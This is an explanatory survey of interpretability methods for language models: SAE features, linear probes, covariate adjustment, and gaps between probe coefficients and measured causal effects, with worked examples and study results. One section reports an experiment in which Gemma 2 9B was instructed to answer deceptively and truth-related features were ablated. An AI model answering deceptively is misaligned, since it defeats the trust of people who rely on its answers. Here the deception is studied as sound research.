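If researchers already suspect what lies behind a misleading correlation, they can take it into account when they select the features. In the example of politicians who talk about national parks, suppose we have 1,000 speeches from a western state with large parks and 1,000 from an eastern state with few. These are invented numbers:

| | Republican speeches | Mention parks | Democratic speeches | Mention parks |
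|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western state | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Eastern state | 300 | 15 (5%) | 700 | 35 (5%) |
| Both | 1,100 | 335 (30%) | 900 | 115 (13%) |

Within each state, the parties mention parks equally often. But a probe trained on the combined data with parks as its only feature would give that feature a coefficient of about 1.1 in favour of "Republican", because the western state has both more parks and more Republican speeches.

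The state here is a covariate, a known property of each text other than its target. Xu and colleagues adapt two methods from economics to select SAE features with covariates in mind. The first subtracts group averages. If text i belongs to group g_i, it replaces the feature values and the target with

$$\tilde z_{ij}=z_{ij}-\bar z_j^{(g_i)},\qquad \tilde y_i=y_i-\bar y^{(g_i)}$$

and fits an L1-penalised regression to the results. In the example, a western speech that mentions parks gets the value 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, whichever party the speaker belongs to. The parks feature is then unrelated to the target and drops out. The method can also give texts from small groups more weight, so that large groups don't dominate the selection.

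Subtracting averages doesn't help if a feature's effect changes direction between groups. Criticism of the president might be a sign of a Democrat in one period and of a Republican in another. The second method therefore adds the product of each feature and the covariate c:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+dc+\sum_j (w_j+v_jc)\,z_j$$

The coefficient of feature j is w_j when c is 0 and w_j + v_j when c is 1. If w_j is 1 and v_j is −2, the coefficient is 1 in one period and −1 in the other, and these opposite effects might cancel out in an ordinary probe.

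Xu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of US bills, arranged into two sets whose true differences they knew. A language model gave each description the methods produced 1 if it meant the same as the true difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. When the relevant topics were rarest, subtracting averages with extra weight for small groups scored 0.73, compared with 0.39 for ordinary L1 selection. When the differences changed direction between periods, the second method scored 0.60, compared with 0.48. Each method did no better than ordinary selection in the setting that suited the other, so researchers need some idea of the problem before choosing a method.

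They also tried the first method on speeches in Congress and transcripts of mathematics lessons. For the lessons, the target was how well teachers dealt with students' mistakes, and the covariate was how they managed behaviour. Ordinary selection produced descriptions such as teachers using "management language to enforce compliance", while the first method produced one about teachers prompting students to explain concepts to one another. Across both datasets, experts rated the descriptions found only by the first method as more helpful than those found only by ordinary selection (3.1 against 2.5 out of 5). This is weak evidence, because there were only five such descriptions from each method and two experts per dataset.

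Xu and colleagues stress that their methods can't identify which covariates matter or correct for omitted ones. If nobody had recorded the speakers' states, the parks feature would have kept its coefficient.

### Why a coefficient can't identify a spurious correlation

Suppose exclamation marks are more common in positive film reviews. Happy reviewers may type more of them, which would make them a genuine clue, or the positive reviews may come from a website that adds one to every headline. Both explanations could produce the same feature values and targets, and so the same coefficients. Telling them apart would require finding out how the reviews were collected or testing the probe on reviews from another source.

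The size of the coefficient doesn't help either. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose simple patterns in texts, each written as a short program that returns true or false. They measured each pattern's odds ratio, which is the odds of a target when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In a probe with one yes-or-no feature and no penalty, the coefficient is the logarithm of this ratio.

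In two film-review datasets, the patterns found were sentiment words, with average odds ratios of about 5, which would give coefficients of about 1.6. In MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for "contradiction", or a coefficient of about 1.1. Sentiment words are a large part of what makes a review positive or negative, but a sentence can contain "never" without contradicting anything. A rule that treated the largest coefficients as spurious would therefore remove the sentiment words before "never".

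A classifier trained on data with a strong correlation may not have learned that correlation. One MNLI pattern, with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10. Ravuru and Srivastava edited sentences to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The predictions of two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, did not shift in the way they would have if the classifiers relied on the pattern.

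Labels can still show that an analysis has gone wrong. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) uses SAE features to estimate causal effects, for example whether reading news on a phone makes people share more articles. An article's topic could be a confounder, because it could affect both which device people use and whether they share the article. The method selects features that predict the device and then compares readers of similar articles.

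The researchers tested the method on simulated data in which they had made religion the confounder, and one of the features it often selected was labelled as being about Bible references. If all the labels had been unrelated to religion, the researchers would have had good reason to distrust the estimate. But sensible labels can't show that the estimate is right, because there may be a confounder that the articles don't reveal, such as the reader's age.

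## Does the language model use the features that the probe picks?

A language model may not use a feature even if the feature has an accurate label and predicts the target on any dataset. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the feature and see what else changes. The answer depends on whether they look at the probe's prediction, a fine-tuned classifier's predicted class, or the language model's next word.

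A feature's coefficient determines exactly how the probe's output changes when the feature is removed. Suppose "praise" has a coefficient of 1.2 and an activation of 2 on a review for which the probe's log-odds of "positive" are 1.2. Setting the feature to zero lowers the log-odds by 2.4, to −1.2, and the probability of "positive" falls from 77% to 23%. This calculation doesn't involve the language model.

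Fine-tuning, or further training, can turn a language model into a classifier with outputs such as "Sports" and "Business". A feature in the middle of such a model can affect the predicted class only through later layers, which a separate probe's coefficients don't describe. The coefficients also don't describe how the feature affects a language model's ordinary output, which is a probability for every possible next token. That output might not include anything that corresponds to the probe's target.

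### Information that the model has but doesn't use

While a model processes "We saw it on Tuesday and the acting was", its activations may well record the day. A probe could then recover "Tuesday" from them, even though the day hardly affects whether the next word is "superb". Later layers may not use information that an earlier layer carries.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses a property, such as part of speech, by removing the property from BERT's activations and measuring how its word predictions changed. How well an ordinary probe could recover a property was not correlated with how much removing it changed the predictions.

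Such a test must remove all of the property and nothing else. If traces remain, the model can still use them, and the property will seem unimportant. If the removal also damages other information, the property will seem more important than it is.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives a simple example of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. Two numbers in the activations always have the same value, and the model's output equals the second one. A probe on the first number gets a coefficient of 1, because that number predicts the output perfectly. But changing the first number alone has no effect on the output.

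### Why the observations can't settle it

That paper, from October 2026, also proves a more general result. Write F(x) for the model's output when its activations are x, for instance the log-probability of a particular answer. Ordinary prompts reveal F only at the activations that those prompts produce. Now take a direction ζ in which the observed activations never differ from one another, pick one of them, x₁, and define a second function:

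$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta\cdot(x-x_1)$$

The added term is zero for every observed x, so both functions give the same output on every prompt, and therefore the same correlations, differences in class means and probe coefficients. But if an intervention shifts the activations by u on average, its effect under the second function differs by u · ζ. Unless u is a combination of differences between observed activations, we can choose ζ to give u · ζ any value, so the observations are consistent with any effect of the intervention.

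Similarly, someone who has only walked along an east-west road may know the height of every point on it but not whether the land rises to the north.

The limitation is severe in the paper's experiments. The researchers compared prompts that shared an answer and a length, in groups of at most 11, so the activations in a group could differ in at most ten independent directions out of thousands. A typical steering edit adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, and nearly all of that edit lay outside those directions. With a huge and varied collection of texts, the activations might differ in every direction, and the proof would no longer rule out answering the question from observations alone.

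Researchers who have the model itself can avoid the problem. They can calculate the gradient, which gives the output's response to a tiny change in each activation, and multiply it by the change they plan to make. This takes one extra pass through the model per prompt. Write α for the average effect that the gradients predict and ρ for the effect that a linear probe implies. The paper shows that

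$$\rho-\alpha=s+c-e$$

The term s, the Stein residual, appears when the output isn't a linear function of the feature's activation. Suppose the output is 0 when the activation is below 1, and 1 when it is above 2. If half the prompts have an activation of 0 and the rest have 3, the probe's slope is 1/3. But a small change to the activation doesn't change the output on any of these prompts, because the output is constant around both values.

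The omitted-variable term, c, covers whatever varies with the feature in the data but stays fixed in the intervention, such as the second of the two identical numbers. Correlated features also make coefficients hard to interpret, as Haufe and colleagues showed. Token position matters too, because an ablation may change a feature on every token, while the probe uses only its value on the last one.

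The edit–gradient covariance, e, arises in ablations because they remove a different amount from each prompt. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on one prompt, where each unit adds 1 to the output, and 0 on another, where a unit would add nothing. Removing the feature lowers the output by 4 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, an average of 2. Multiplying the average amount removed (2) by the average sensitivity (0.5) gives only 1.

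### How large is the gap?

The researchers compared probe coefficients with the measured effects of the features in GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE for each model. The tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. Each probe used one feature's direction at the last token to predict the log-probability of the answer. For the ten features with the largest coefficients in each task, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect of a small push in the feature's direction.

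They also ablated features one at a time and checked whether each prediction had the right sign:

| Model | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe predicts no change when a feature is inactive on the last token, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe's figures therefore don't mean that it usually predicts a change in the wrong direction.

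Probes that average over all tokens almost never have this blind spot, but they still matched the gradients poorly. The effect the gradients predicted was typically only 6% to 30% as large as the one the probes implied, and the two had opposite signs for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model and the kind of average.

Probe coefficients were also worse than gradients at picking out features that affect the model's answer. When the researchers ablated sets of up to ten features with large gradient-based effects on new prompts, the answer's log-probability changed by 0.31 to 2.17 standard deviations. Ablating the sets with the largest probe coefficients changed it by less than 0.03. The gradient method was likely to do better because it selects features for this effect, but the coefficient sets had almost no effect at all. Many of their features were probably inactive on the new prompts,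 since features that are rarely active can have large coefficients.

For example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The researchers had ranked 39 features for this kind of question by an importance score calculated from activations and outputs. Ablating the top feature raised the probability only to 35.3%. Ablating the 23rd feature raised it to 40.3%, although this changed the activations by only a quarter as much. The gradients predicted both changes closely.

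This example is weaker evidence against probes than it seems. The ranking came from a different score, and the single-feature probe coefficients rank these two features correctly, with −0.091 for the influential one and 0.004 for the other. The researchers also picked the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the gradient method to have done better.

Gradients can also fail, particularly when the change is large. For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", gradients predicted that ablating either of two sets of ten features would make "Italian" more likely, but both ablations made it less likely.

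All of these probes had an advantage over the film-review probe because they predicted the model's own output rather than a person's verdict. If a review ends with "9/10", a feature for high scores will predict the person's verdict very well, but it may have little influence on the next word the model writes.

### A truth probe and the model's answers

Probes can still help identify some features that the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that predicts truthfulness from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it preferred "True" or "False". They then ranked 16,384 SAE features by how well each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's preference responded to the feature, as measured by gradients.

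Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would have produced about 2. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27%. Ablating random features changed 1% of answers. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, but it shifted the probe's output about five times as much as ablating the shared features did. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the ablations hadn't simply broken it.

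The shared features had to pass a gradient test, so their larger effect is unsurprising. The comparison between 6% and 1% is more useful for judging probes, and it suggests that alignment with a probe is weak evidence that the model uses a feature. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by combining alignment with how active each feature was, and these changed 17.6% of answers. A feature's contribution to a probe may therefore be a better guide to whether the model uses it than its weight alone.

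Even the influential features didn't control honesty. In a test on 800 statements, ablating shared features changed 86 of the model's answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", without making the answers more accurate. Someone who saw the label "truthfulness" on such features might have expected a quite different result.

### Professors and nurses

The most convincing result for labels comes from an experiment in which people chose which features to remove by reading what each one meant. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every training example right by recognising gender.

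The classifier was a logistic regression on the average activations in the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers didn't retrain the language model. They used gradients to estimate how ablating each SAE feature in the model would affect the classifier, and found 67 features with substantial effects.

They then examined each feature's strongest activations on general text and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that was active on "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to a person's profession and ablated them. They call this method SHIFT.

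For the test, they used equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablating them and retraining the probe | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

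The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. SHIFT came close to 50% without any biographies of male nurses or female professors in the training data.

This success supports the claims that the classifier depended on the 55 features and that the researchers understood the features. Ablating the 55 would have changed little if the classifier hadn't depended on them. Had the researchers misunderstood the features, they would have removed many of the useful ones and kept many that tracked gender. If they had chosen 55 features to ablate at random, they would have kept only about two of the 12 relevant ones on average.

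Marks and colleagues also used the correct gender labels to select the 55 features with the largest effect on recognising gender. The resulting classifier was no better at recognising professions (88.5%) and did worse on its weakest group (62.9%). They abandoned a version that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

However, the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, after seeing both what activated each feature and how it affected the model's output. An automatic label is usually based only on what activates the feature. The task also required a fairly coarse distinction between gender and profession, much like the one between birds and backgrounds. And the output was the classifier's decision, so the experiment doesn't show how Pythia uses these features when it generates text.

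### Classifiers made from language models

Fine-tuning trains a model to use whatever information helps with the task. A feature that predicts a fine-tuned classifier's output may therefore be more likely to influence that output than such a feature would be in an ordinary language model, but researchers still need to test whether it does.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, ran such tests on seven language models they had adapted to classify news topics, film reviews and tweets. They extracted 20 features per model and task, replaced the model's activations with a reconstruction from those features, and removed one feature at a time to see whether the predicted class changed.

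They distinguish a feature's average effect over all texts from its effect on the texts that activate it. Suppose a feature is active in 5% of texts and removing it changes the class of 40% of those. Its effect over the whole dataset is only 2%, but it matters a great deal to the texts concerned. The table gives the effect on activating texts, with ranges across the seven models:

| Method | Predictions changed | Texts that activate a feature | Coherence |
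|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 2–16% | 18–45% | 0.06–0.31 |
| ClassifSAE | 10–18% | 8–10% | 0.35–0.47 |
| HI-Concept | 7–34% | 39–62% | 0.06–0.20 |

The coherence score measures the similarity in meaning between texts that activate the same feature. ClassifSAE, the researchers' own method, trains an SAE together with a small classifier that imitates the model's decisions. HI-Concept trains its features to affect the output, and they had the largest effects in most of the models. However, they were active in about half of all texts and were much less coherent. Choosing features only by their causal effect could therefore produce ones that are hard to label.

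Many tools for exploring classifiers don't include ablations. SAEfarer, the tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, counts how the classifier sorted the articles that activate a feature. For example, a user can look for features that are common among Sci/Tech articles misclassified as Business. In a pilot study, five PhD students found the feature rankings helpful, but some of the "errors" looked reasonable to them, and they couldn't tell from the short excerpts whether the classifier or the dataset was wrong.

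A high ranking shows that a feature and an error occur together. A feature for company names, for example, might cause the error, or it might be common in articles that are hard to sort for other reasons. The ranking is a good way to choose which features to ablate.

### Clear labels with inconsistent effects

People often expect a feature with a clear label to have a matching effect on the output, for example that a feature for France always makes "France" more likely. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested how consistent such effects are in Gemma 2 2B. They removed a feature in up to 64 contexts, recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, and checked whether the pattern was the same each time.

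A feature's effects almost never shared a single direction. Among features that helped the model recall which country a city is in, they did so for 5 of 7,715 features in one SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in a third. Between 14% and 36% had effects that varied in a few main directions. Hoang and colleagues also examined features active across tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Only 3 of the 239 selected features had a single consistent direction, and most didn't fit any of the patterns the researchers had defined.

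The model may use these features even though their effects are inconsistent. In a task that required matching words to answers given in the prompt, ablating nine features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The effect of a feature that helps with copying should vary with the prompt, making "apple" more likely in one and "car" in another. Likewise, a "praise" feature might favour "superb" after "the acting was" and "recommend" after "I would". A test that looked for one fixed set of words could miss a feature that the model uses often.

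These results come from one layer of one model and depend on the researchers' thresholds for what counts as a pattern. The researchers also didn't test whether the features' labels were right.

*Steering LLMs?* reports a more encouraging result. The researchers labelled features by how well they predicted the tags on Stack Exchange posts, then fixed a feature at a high activation while Gemma 2 answered unrelated requests. GPT-4o rated whether the answers included the topic in the label. The paper describes the features as "surprisingly causal of their identified labels", even without the full method's filter, which removes features that seem unlikely to affect the output.

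Features that predict a topic can often make the model write about it. But the researchers set the features' activations to values between 100 and 575 and picked the best value for each feature. A feature that makes the model write about baseball when set that high may contribute little when the model writes about baseball without intervention.

### What ablation leaves open

The model may use a feature even if ablating it has only a small effect. If "praise" and "acclaim" are near-duplicates, the model can use one when researchers ablate the other, so they should ablate related features together. The model may also get the same information from the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't capture. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used, this part accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation.

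A large effect can be misleading too. Setting a feature to zero may produce a combination of activations that never normally occurs in the model, and this abnormal state may be what changes the output. Replacing the activation with its average is sometimes less disruptive. Removing random features that are similarly active, as Hoang and colleagues did, shows how much damage to expect from the procedure itself.

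A large effect from ablating a feature doesn't confirm its label either. If a feature for exclamation marks is labelled "praise", ablating it might well make a model judge film reviews less favourably. This would show that the model uses the feature, but only testing the label itself could reveal the mistake. Absorption causes a similar problem, because ablating a feature can also remove information that its label doesn't cover.

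The result also applies only to the output that the researchers measured. To test whether a model judges film reviews by its "praise" feature, they would need to ask it for a verdict on new reviews, ablate the feature and its near-duplicates, and measure the change in the probability of "positive". Measuring the model's predictions for the next word of an unfinished review wouldn't test this, because the feature could easily affect those predictions and not the verdict, or the reverse.
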